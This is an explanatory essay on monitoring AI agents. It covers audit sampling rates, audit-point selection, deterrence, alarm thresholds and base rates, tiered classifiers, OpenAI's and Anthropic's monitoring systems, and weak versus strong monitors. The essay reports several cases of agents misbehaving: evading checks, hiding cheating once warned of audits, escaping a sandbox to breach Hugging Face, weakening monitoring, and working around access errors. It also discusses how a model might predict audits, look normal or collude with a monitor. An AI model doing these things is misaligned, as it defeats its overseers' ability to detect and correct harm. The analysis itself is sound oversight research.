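When a company samples some traffic at a higher rate than the rest, the raw number of finds is misleading because most will come from the traffic it sampled most heavily. The usual correction is to count each find as 1 ÷ r cases, where r is the sampling rate for that traffic. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) gave the general method in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement from a Finite Universe*.

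The correction works because a harmful trajectory with sampling rate r has probability r of entering the sample. It adds 1 ÷ r to the total if it is sampled and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds r × (1 ÷ r) = 1, the correct count for one harmful trajectory.

Suppose that a month's checks find four harmful trajectories, three in traffic sampled at 25% and one in traffic sampled at 0.2%:

- three finds at 25%: 3 × 4 = 12
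- one find at 0.2%: 1 × 500 = 500
- estimated total: 512

Nearly all of the estimate comes from one find. If the sample had missed that trajectory, the estimate would have been 12, even though the agents had behaved identically. The typical error is about 500, as large as the estimate, and a single find at a 0.2% sampling rate is consistent with anything from about a dozen cases to nearly 2,800.

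The estimate of 512 is a poor one to publish by itself, but the company can use it to decide where to look next. If the company raises the sampling rate in that traffic to 5% for the next month and there are about 500 cases, the sample will include about 25 of them, and the typical error will fall to about 100. Without the weighting, a manager might have seen three cases found in one part of the traffic and one in the other, and put more effort into the wrong part.

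The method works only if every harmful case has some chance of being selected. If the company never samples some kind of traffic, the estimate leaves out any harm in it. thezvi objects to Anthropic leaving some kinds of steps out of its monitoring because he worries that a model could learn where nobody looks. He argues for a small random chance of checking every output, however harmless it seems. That would also let the estimate cover all of the company's traffic.

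OpenAI runs a check of this kind by giving extra review to a random 5% of the activity that its first screen has cleared. Each harmful case found in that sample represents about 20 that the first screen let through.

People outside the company can't do these calculations unless it publishes its rates. If it reports four harmful trajectories but no rates, the total could be four or 512. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends that companies report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring.

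### Choosing audit points among cooperating agents

When several agents work on one task, the timing of a check also matters. Suppose a research agent invents a figure, a second agent puts it in a table, and a third summarises the table. A check on the first agent can prevent three faulty outputs. Checking only at the end means untangling all three, and the system may have to redo everything.

In *BRA-Audit*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem of where to place a limited number of audit points. Their system draws a graph of outputs, with an arrow from each output to those that depend on it. An auditor, another language model, reads an audit point together with everything that fed into it since the previous audit points. If the auditor finds something unsafe, the system blocks that part of the work and redoes it.

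To choose the points, the system gives every output a weight:

weight = rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced it × number of outputs it can affect, including itself

For each output, the system then adds the output's own weight to the weights of everything unchecked that feeds into it. The sum over all outputs is the *cumulative exposure*. The system repeatedly picks the audit point that reduces this sum most, until it has used up its budget.

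For example, four agents might work in a line, where A's output feeds B, B's feeds C, and C's feeds D. If the system audited all four in the previous round, their weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, because an error by A can affect all four outputs and an error by D only one. Auditing A removes its weight from the three outputs after it, a reduction of 4 × 3 = 12. Auditing B removes the weights of A and B from two outputs, a reduction of (4 + 3) × 2 = 14. The reduction is (4 + 3 + 2) × 1 = 9 for C and zero for D, so the system audits B. If the system had last audited A three rounds ago, A's weight would be 12. Auditing A would then remove 36 and auditing B only 30, so the system would audit A.

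In the experiments, 20% of the agents had instructions to make the task fail by spreading false claims and corrupted results. On a set of coordination problems with 4 to 16 agents, the average score was 0.816 without an attack and 0.441 with one. BRA-Audit raised it to 0.821, but roughly doubled token use, from 26,700 in the unattacked system to 54,500.

The comparison with random placement is the most informative because it shows what the choice of points adds. With checks on 40% of the candidate points, BRA-Audit scored 0.860 on logic questions, compared with 0.820 for random placement. On a task of generating research ideas, BRA-Audit scored 0.902 and random placement scored 0.821. Their token use was within about 3% of each other. The gap on the logic questions amounts to about six of the 150 questions. Wang and colleagues ran each configuration three times and the results varied little,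 but I wouldn't be surprised by a smaller gap on other questions.

Wang and colleagues also report that BRA-Audit used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens, but only compared with the two alternatives that used the most, in which agents inspect one another in every round or debate their answers. Both alternatives scored somewhat higher (0.836 and 0.866) than BRA-Audit on the coordination problems. Two other methods used fewer tokens than BRA-Audit but recovered much less of the lost performance.

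More checking also led to more false alarms. On logic questions with no attack, the auditor raised no false alarms when it checked 20% of the points, but it raised them in 4.67% of cases at 40% and in 12% when it checked every point. Accuracy under attack still rose with each increase in checking, from 0.760 at 20% to 0.893 when the auditor checked every point.

An audit rate of 40% is 200 times Anthropic's 0.2%, and it's an open question whether choosing audit points carefully would help as much at the lower rate. The malicious agents in these tests were also instructed to spread errors but weren't instructed to work around the audits. The graph and the audit history determine which points BRA-Audit chooses, so an agent that knew both could in principle predict the next ones. Because the choice isn't random, reviewers also can't estimate the total number of errors by counting each one they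 find as 1 ÷ r.

### Whether random audits deter people

Sampling might also deter harm. If people know that somebody may check their work, they may behave better even when nobody does, so a low sampling rate could prevent far more harm than it catches.

Game theorists study this with inspection games. Suppose a factory owner gains 10 by breaking a rule if no inspector comes, and loses 90 if one does. At an inspection rate of p, the owner expects to gain 10(1 − p) − 90p, which is zero at p = 10%. An inspection costs the inspector 1 and an undetected violation costs 20, so inspecting is worthwhile only if the owner breaks the rule more than 5% of the time. If neither side can commit to a plan, the inspector ends up inspecting 10% of the time and the owner breaking the rule 5% of the time.

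*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) concludes that larger penalties in games like this reduce inspections rather than violations. Raising the owner's loss from 90 to 990 reduces the inspection rate to 1%, but violations stay at 5% because their rate depends only on the inspector's costs. With the original loss of 90, an inspector who can publicly commit to a rate slightly above 10% does better, since an offender would then expect to lose more than it gains. A company that fixes its sampling rate in software is in roughly this position. But for a 0.2% rate to deter violations, an offender who is caught would have to lose at least 499 times what it stood to gain.

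Field experiments show that audits can change what people do under some conditions. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages, where the government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Telling randomly chosen villages beforehand that an audit was certain reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Because this effect came from a 100% audit rate, it may not hold at lower rates.

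Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants there normally choose and pay the private auditors who measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, sent other staff to repeat a random selection of the measurements, and in the second year paid auditors for accuracy.

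The auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment can't separate the effect of the random repeat measurements from that of the other changes, and auditors who no longer depend on the plant for their income have less reason to lie.

Another Gujarat experiment by the same economists, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), is less encouraging for random checks. They doubled the inspection rate for some plants, assigning the extra inspections at random, and those plants complied only slightly more. Using a model of how the regulator normally works, they estimated that inspections it aims at suspected heavy polluters reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The regulator mostly penalized extreme polluters,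 so a random visit to an ordinary offender had few consequences.

Danish taxpayers did respond to random audits. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on more than 40,000 tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. Those audited reported more income on their own the following year. The researchers also had letters sent to randomly selected employees, threatening an audit with a probability of either 50% or 100%. The letters raised reported income, and the 100% letter raised it more.

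In Denmark, tax evasion was close to zero on income that employers and banks reported independently to the tax authority, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Independent reporting seems to have deterred evasion more than the threat of a random audit did, which is some support for logging agents' actions outside the agents' control.

### Whether audits would deter an AI agent

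The people in these experiments knew about the audits, knew they were breaking a rule, and had money to lose. An AI agent might not meet any of these conditions.

The prospect of an audit can deter an agent from a violation only if the agent recognises it as one. Judging by their reasoning, the agents in Anthropic's incidents mostly didn't. In the January incident, the model never questioned whether anybody had authorised it to attack its targets. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it acted against real systems. Anthropic believes this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. But whether the model was mistaken or rationalising, an auditor would have had nothing to object to if its conclusion had been true.

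It's also unclear what would count as a penalty. A company can stop the run, withdraw the agent's access or retrain the model, but whether any of these is a loss depends on what the model is trying to achieve, which its overseers are unsure about. The Danish taxpayers remembered their audits a year later, whereas a language model normally remembers nothing between runs unless somebody gives it a record or trains it on the result. Training on audit results could teach the model to avoid the behaviour, or to avoid getting caught. Anthropic was worried enough about the second possibility to modify the classifier it uses in training environments so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

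There is a little direct evidence on how a model reacts to the prospect of a check. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. According to thezvi, this model cheated less when its instructions described the task as a test for cheating, but when told that somebody would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done. This is only one model, trained to behave badly, so it's weak evidence about ordinary agents, but it suggests that a model can respond to the threat of an audit without behaving any better.

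Having many copies of one model could make deterrence stronger or weaker. A taxpayer who cheats risks only their own money, but one bad trajectory could lead a company to retrain or withdraw a model running in 30,000 places. A model that cared about its other copies would have a lot to lose from being caught once, while one that cared only about finishing its current task would have almost nothing to lose. Nobody has shown which description fits current models better, or whether either does.

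Deterrence would also require agents to know about the sampling, which carries a risk. Anthropic left some specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public Risk Report, partly to keep them out of future training data, as ai.rud.is notes. But the sampling rates are public, so a later model that has read them could learn both that Anthropic may check its work and that the chance of a check was one in 5,000 for some traffic.

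## How a monitor scores actions and where the alarm is set

Sampling determines which trajectories a monitor reads. The monitor then either flags each one for further review or lets it pass, usually based on a score it assigns.

### From transcript to flag

In the deleted test example, the company decides before any scoring whether the monitor receives the deletion alone, the deletion with the user's request, or the whole trajectory with the chain of thought. Nagarajan and colleagues found that adding a full log can make a model less accurate, but the chain of thought seems worth including. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

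Somebody then writes the question the monitor has to answer. "Did the agent delete a file?" is easy to answer, but a monitor asking it would flag many ordinary clean-ups. "Did the agent do something the user would object to, without reporting it?" is closer to what the company wants to know, but the monitor needs much more of the record to answer it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds a broader question, drawn from the misbehaviour of a model built to work alone for long periods: "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

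The monitor outputs a number. If the monitor is a language model, it might be instructed to give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Another kind of monitor, an activation probe, uses a model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the internal numbers a model computes for every token as it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe of this kind that screens conversations with Anthropic's models. The probe needs almost no extra compute, far less than a language model monitor, because the model has to produce the activations anyway.

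Finally, the company picks the threshold for a flag. Suppose the monitor gives the deleted test a score of 6 out of 10. A reviewer will see it if the threshold is 5 but not if it is 7, even though the agent's action and the monitor's score are the same in both cases.

A score of 6 doesn't mean the run has a 60% chance of being harmful. Even a probe's score of 0.6 means that only if the traffic has about the same share of harmful cases as the probe's training examples. Developers usually train on sets with plenty of harmful examples, while real traffic may contain very few.

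### What happens when the threshold moves

Lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. To improve one without worsening the other, the company needs a better monitor or better information for the monitor to read.

Cunningham and colleagues used both of the common ways to choose a threshold. They set the threshold of their more accurate classifier so that it would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats. This fixes the false alarm rate in advance, and the company has to accept whatever catch rate results. They also used a cheaper classifier to select conversations for the accurate one to check, and set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the examples from their internal tests. This fixes the catch rate, at least for known kinds of harm, but the accurate classifier then has to check however many conversations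 are flagged.

Both methods depend on the examples used. A threshold that flags 0.1% of ordinary chats might flag far more of a coding agent's output, which is full of commands and error messages. A classifier that catches nearly every test example may still do badly on a kind of harm the testers never thought of.

Companies also adjust thresholds after seeing a monitor in use. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can pause a session and ask the user to look, so each false alarm interrupts the user's work. The company made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to cause fewer needless interruptions. Before restoring access to the model, OpenAI had replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It says the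 later tuning didn't weaken the safeguards but gives no figures. A replay result applies only to the threshold used at the time, so the company would need to repeat the replay after each change to confirm this.

### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million trajectories, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful trajectories and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

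- 100 harmful trajectories × 90% = 90 true flags
- 9,999,900 harmless trajectories × 0.1% = about 10,000 false flags
- precision: 90 ÷ 10,090 = about 0.9%

A reviewer who opened these flags in random order would read about 112 for each harmful trajectory, compared with 100,000 without the monitor.

Most people guess a much higher precision, because they consider the monitor's accuracy and forget how rare the harm is. This mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000) applied the idea to software that watches computer logs for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office network with a million log records and two break-ins a day. Each break-in leaves traces in ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 are evidence of a break-in.

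Even if the detector caught every one of those records, its false alarm rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false alarm rate, lowering the catch rate to 70% would reduce precision by only 8 points, to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2% even with a perfect catch rate. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such systems, and he expected the person on duty to soon learn to ignore the alarms.

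A company can increase precision by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more harmful trajectories. The table assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless trajectories follow bell curves of the same width, far enough apart that one threshold gives the example's rates of 90% and 0.1%. The other rows show the results of moving that threshold.

| False alarm rate | Harmful trajectories caught, of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
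|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 74 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 54 | 100 | 35% |
| 0.0001% | 35 | 10 | 78% |

When the threshold is strict enough that most flags are real, the monitor misses nearly two-thirds of the harm. The best row depends on how serious a missed case would be. Raising the false alarm rate from 0.01% to 0.1% catches 16 more harmful trajectories but adds 9,000 false alarms, or about 560 for each extra catch. At ten minutes per flag, each extra catch takes 94 hours of reading, which would be worthwhile for a leaked customer database but not for a deleted test.

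Real scores won't follow exact bell curves, and the harmful curve is the less certain of the two because developers have few real examples of harmful runs. An agent might also make its harmful runs look more normal. If that lowered their average score by one standard deviation (a measure of the curve's width), the same threshold would catch 61 of them instead of 90. The number of false alarms wouldn't change, so the daily workload would look almost the same.

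The percentage of unflagged trajectories that are harmless is misleading in a different way. Only 10 of the roughly 9,989,910 unflagged trajectories are harmful. A company could therefore truthfully announce that 99.9999% of what its monitor clears is harmless, but the figure would be 99.999% even if the monitor never flagged anything.

Axelsson thought the problem would get worse, since faster computers would produce more log data while the number of break-ins probably wouldn't rise as fast. It's less clear that this holds for AI agents, because they produce both the logs and the harm. Doubling the number of agents may well double the number of harmful trajectories. The base rate and the precision would then stay the same, but the number of false alarms would still double.

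### A cheap check first and an expensive one second

A more accurate monitor would improve every row of the table, but accurate monitors tend to be expensive to run. Companies therefore often run a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on the cases the first check sends on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea, which predates language models, to Viola and Jones, whose 2001 work on detecting objects in images used a low-compute layer to throw out the vast majority of negative examples quickly.

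Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit per trajectory, the expensive check costs 50, and the cheap check sends 2% of trajectories to the expensive one. The average cost per trajectory is then 1 + 2% × 50 = 2 units, compared with 50 for running the expensive check on everything.

The drawback is a lower catch rate, because a harmful trajectory now reaches a reviewer only if both checks flag it. If the cheap check forwards 95% of the harmful trajectories and the expensive one flags 90% of those, the system catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The loss may be smaller in practice. Both checks probably catch the same blatant cases, so the cases the cheap check drops may be ones the expensive check would have missed anyway. If the expensive check would catch 90% of all harmful trajectories on its own, the combined rate must be between 85% and 90%.

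In the example with 10 million trajectories, the expensive check would read about 200,000. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless ones among them, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and 86 true flags, a precision of nearly 8%. A false alarm rate of 2% is therefore acceptable for the cheap check, though it would be far too high for a monitor that sent its flags directly to people. The cheap check must still catch most of the harmful trajectories, because no later check sees the ones it misses.

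*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) examines another rule for what to pass on. The faster classifier settles the clear cases and passes on those whose score falls within a margin of its threshold. Widening the margin passes on more cases, which takes longer but misses less. On four of the five data sets, widening it from 0.05 to 0.15 changed the accuracy score by no more than a few thousandths. On the fifth, which dealt with toxic language, the threshold was 0.15, so the wider margin extended down to a score of zero. Most cases went on to the slowest stage, and the time per check rose from about 59 to 75 milliseconds.

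Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous conversations show how far costs can fall. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and the new one adds about 1%. The company got there in several steps:

1. It replaced the original pair of classifiers with a single one that reads both sides of the conversation. This cost about 50% more.
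2. It put a cheaper classifier in front, about a third as expensive as the main one, which passed on around 10% of traffic. Together with a newer main model and other engineering changes, this reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4.
3. It used a probe as the cheap check, and combined a probe with a classifier for the expensive one. This reduced the cost by a further factor of 8.

The figures are reasonably consistent, since 23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 5.4 ÷ 8 is about 0.8%. Tiering accounts for only part of the total reduction. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newer main classifier alone cut compute to a third, so adding the cheaper classifier reduced it further by a factor of only about 1.8.

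That classifier also used most of the compute. If the main classifier uses 1 unit per conversation, the first-stage classifier uses a third of a unit on every conversation. The main one runs on only 10% of conversations, so it adds an average of 0.1 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. Reducing the main classifier's compute would therefore have saved little, which is why a probe that needs almost no compute made such a difference. In an earlier experiment on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, a classifier that reused the model's own computations slightly outperformed a separate one that added about 25% to the compute, though the researchers warned that it still had to be tested against people trying to beat it.

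These classifiers detect a fairly narrow set of dangerous subjects in conversations. An agent can do harm in many more ways, so a company that monitors agents may not find a probe that can safely clear 90% of the traffic.

### When weak signs add up

In some harmful runs, no single action scores high enough to cross any sensible alarm threshold. A monitor can still detect these runs by adding up weak evidence from many steps.

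A sign's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the sign is in a harmful run than in a harmless one. A flag from the monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900. Multiplying the odds of harm before the flag (about 1 to 100,000) by 900 gives the odds after it, about 1 to 111, which is the same 0.9% precision as before.

Now suppose that each action in a run shows a much weaker sign, such as opening a file the agent doesn't obviously need, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the signs are independent, the combined ratio after 20 actions is 1.5^20, or about 3,300, which is stronger evidence than the single flag. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that still raises the chance of harm to only about 3%. It would take 29 such signs to make harm more likely than not.

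The calculation also assumes that all 20 actions show the sign, which would be unusual even in a harmful run. If the sign appears in 30% of the actions in harmful runs and 20% of those in harmless runs, an action with the sign has a ratio of 1.5. An action without it has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875, which is slight evidence that the run is harmless. A typical harmful run of 20 actions would have six with the sign and 14 without it, for a combined ratio of only 1.5^6 × 0.875^14, or about 1.8. The run would need about 290 actions to reach 3,300 at this rate.

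Independence is the weakest assumption. The actions in one run share a task, a set of files and a writing style. If an agent is doing legitimate security testing, all 20 of its actions may look suspicious for the same harmless reason, and the twentieth tells the monitor hardly anything new. When the scores follow bell curves and every pair is equally correlated, the 20 signs are worth only 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × correlation) independent ones:

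| Correlation between scores | Equivalent number of independent signs | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3,325 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

If a monitor multiplied the ratios as if they were independent, it would rate a run as 3,300 times more suspicious even though the evidence supported only a factor of five. It would raise many high-confidence false alarms, mostly about people with unusual but legitimate jobs.

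Adding a different kind of detector may help more than collecting further scores from the same one. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and separate classifier picked up partly different signals, so the two together did better than either alone.

Long runs also raise more false alarms if a monitor flags a run whenever any single action passes the threshold, instead of adding up scores. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per action, again assuming independence, the chance of at least one false flag is 4% for a harmless run of 40 actions and 63% for one of 1,000. A false alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also says whether it applies to tokens, actions or whole runs. The problem is extreme for probes because they score every token. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on averages over a window of consecutive tokens, so that one stray high value can't flag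 a whole conversation.

Another option is to wait before responding to a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from Axelsson's problem that when few users are hackers, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It analyses policies that use a waiting time as a compromise. Waiting makes sense if an intruder does harm slowly, but much less if an agent can delete a database in one step.

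### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a working monitor for the coding agents its staff use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the monitor was built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models at the time, rather than on a weaker trusted model. It received the full conversation, including messages from the user, developer and agent, the chain of thought, and every tool call and its output.

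The monitor looked for behaviour that didn't fit the user's intent or broke the company's security and compliance rules. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of it ending and gave it a category and a severity level. Severity levels work like several thresholds on one scale, so a company can send different cases to different people. OpenAI reserved the highest level for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which an agent consistently pursues a hidden plan. Moderate alerts went to two teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents. People saw only the conversations the monitor flagged, which limited how much of their colleagues' work they read.

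The monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest alert level.

That is roughly seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team can investigate properly. If the total was 30 million trajectories, the monitor raised a moderate alert for one in 30,000, or 0.003%. The hypothetical monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate would have raised 30,000 false alarms on the same traffic. So either OpenAI's monitor is far more precise or its threshold for a moderate alert is high, and the published numbers are consistent with both. Tarre gives no figure for how many of the alerts proved justified. The deliberate tests also add true alerts that don't reflect how often agents misbehave on their own.

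The alerts helped OpenAI improve its instructions to agents. In one case, an agent met an "access denied" error and tried several ways around it before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of its instructions had encouraged this, and changing them made similar incidents less common but didn't stop them. More generally, the company found agents that were too eager to finish a task, but no evidence of goals beyond the task.

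Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic went unmonitored, mostly in custom or local set-ups. On 30 million trajectories, that could still be as many as 30,000. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but OpenAI acknowledged it couldn't yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

The March system covered coding agents in ordinary internal use. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation where OpenAI hadn't switched on its misalignment monitors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), so no alarm threshold would have helped.

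In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a wider, multi-stage system. Probes run on every token the agent produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

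This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. That is sensible for serious breaches, but it would be unworkable at a precision of 0.9%, because the teams would have to clear or pause more than 100 harmless runs for each harmful one. The automated investigators therefore have to remove nearly all false alarms before anyone is called.

OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing that the monitored models use, with large differences between kinds of work. That is about 20 times Anthropic's figure for its conversation classifiers. The two systems do different jobs, so the comparison is weak evidence of which company is more efficient, but it suggests that investigating agents takes much more computing than screening chats for a few subjects.

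By late October the system had four layers:

- **Probes.** OpenAI tunes these to miss as little as possible, at the price of extra false alarms. The random 5% check on what they clear is there because OpenAI is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.
- **A reviewer model.** This reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted.
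- **An investigating agent.** This can read the agent's whole history, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, and another for behaviour that alignment researchers should study.
- **A final automated investigation.** For sensitive work, this compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

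The random 5% could easily be the most expensive part of such a design. In the earlier example with costs of 1 and 50, it would raise the average cost from 2 to about 4.5 units and catch only about 0.2% more of the harmful trajectories, so it is mainly useful for estimating what the probes miss.

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and its internal coding traffic skip the bottom layer, the probes, and go directly to the reviewer model because the probes are so sensitive. That makes sense if the probes would send most of this traffic to the reviewer anyway, since they would then save little money. The reviewer model checks these agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, so that a long turn can't go unread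 for hours.

Coverage has also grown. Diario TI reports that for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment where the model uses tools. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that monitoring covers all internal deployments that use tools and most other settings, inside and outside the company.

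OpenAI also tracks the flags from one training step to the next to spot new behaviour and relapses, as *How we measure alignment* describes. A monitor with a mediocre catch rate can still be useful for this, because a sudden rise in flags suggests that the model has changed, even if nobody knows how many cases the monitor misses. A fall is harder to interpret, since the model may have improved or become harder to catch.

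To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack. Business Today reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. That would have been plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI ran the test itself, nobody has published an independent check, and the company built the new monitors after studying this incident. The quick detection of the September breach is better evidence, because the company didn't know about it beforehand.

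A monitor can also stop working without any change to its scores or thresholds. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its monitoring system during routine coding work (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

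## Weaker trusted monitors or the strongest model available

OpenAI used one of its most capable models for the coding monitor it described in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, the main monitor for the company's own coding agents was Claude Opus 4.5, one release behind Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent it monitored.

A weaker model is easier to trust as a monitor, but it may not understand what a stronger agent is doing. The strongest model understands more, but it may share the agent's faults or fail to report a copy of itself. Trusted monitoring comes from research on AI control, which studies how to stay safe even if an AI system is trying to do harm.

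### What it means to trust a monitor

Trust in this sense means that a monitor won't deliberately give a low score to harm it recognizes. This is separate from accuracy, because a trusted monitor can still miss harm it doesn't understand. A ten-line script that flags every deletion in a test folder misses nearly all harm, but it is completely trustworthy by this standard because it can't miss anything deliberately.

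Weaker models are easier to trust because a model that is bad at deception would probably give itself away eventually. When Anthropic instructed Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main one, the model succeeded just 18% of the time.

This kind of evidence applies better to agents than to monitors. Sabotaging a company's code takes many careful steps, whereas a monitor can let a harmful action through by giving it one low score. The monitor would still have to recognise which cases to let through and avoid doing it so often that people noticed. But that takes much less skill, so a model could be too weak to be a dangerous agent and still be capable of being a dishonest monitor.

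Much of Anthropic's August 2026 case for low risk also depends on the claim that its models lack strong "covert capabilities", and the company concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less true over time. He is sceptical of the evidence because it comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise.

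Another reason to trust a monitor is that people have checked its work. Anthropic's trust in the Claude models that score its alignment tests rests mainly on dozens of hours of human review. Researchers picked a substantial minority of the transcripts they read by random sampling, text searches or other methods that don't depend on a model's scores. Otherwise, a dishonest scorer could influence which transcripts people read. The researchers found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering.

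Suppose researchers spend 30 hours reading 360 random transcripts and agree with the monitor every time. If 2% of runs are harmful, they will have seen about seven harmful runs. Seven correct flags out of seven are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a monitor that misses up to 35% of harmful runs. If only one run in a million involves sabotage, the researchers will almost certainly have seen none and learned nothing about how the monitor handles it.

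A long record of normal behaviour gives some further reassurance, and older models have longer records. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.5 had consistently behaved as expected in real use. However, a model can work for months without ever having a reason to cover for another model.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 as the monitor in a few constructed situations of that kind, where a misaligned model might want to overlook another copy's bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. This is the most direct test of whether the monitor can be trusted, but the samples were small and Opus 4.5 did most of the grading, so the result depends partly on trusting another Claude model.

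### The capability gap

A weak monitor could probably have caught the deleted test, since comparing the agent's final message with the list of remaining files takes little skill. A subtle error in the code that trains a new model is much harder to catch, because that requires knowing what the correct code would look like.

Weak monitors may also raise more false alarms. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied models grading other models' answers without an answer key. Graders underrated models more accurate than themselves because they couldn't give credit for correct answers to questions they got wrong. A monitor with the same problem would flag harmless steps it didn't understand, and a more capable agent would probably take more such steps.

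The size of the gap depends on what the monitor reads as well as on the model. On rules that combined several facts, Nagarajan and colleagues' small model did better than a model more than twice its size once it had a good summary to read.

Always using the previous release as the monitor doesn't keep the capability gap between monitor and agent constant either. thezvi describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth of progress. A monitor that was slightly behind its agents could fall far behind them after a single release. Tests may not reveal this if the transcripts come from old models. Anthropic tested its Opus 4.5 monitor partly on transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and results on those transcripts are weak evidence of how well it can monitor an agent stronger than itself.

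### The argument over OpenAI's choice

When OpenAI described its monitor, a reader raised an objection with Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at the company. If the latest model started scheming, wouldn't the copy monitoring it just decide not to report it? The reader added that the whole point of monitoring is that we don't trust the AIs.

Williams agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it. But he still thought it made sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models for now. One reason was that the misalignment OpenAI saw was mostly an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to. A model with that fault has no obvious reason to protect another copy of itself. He also said that OpenAI checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models.

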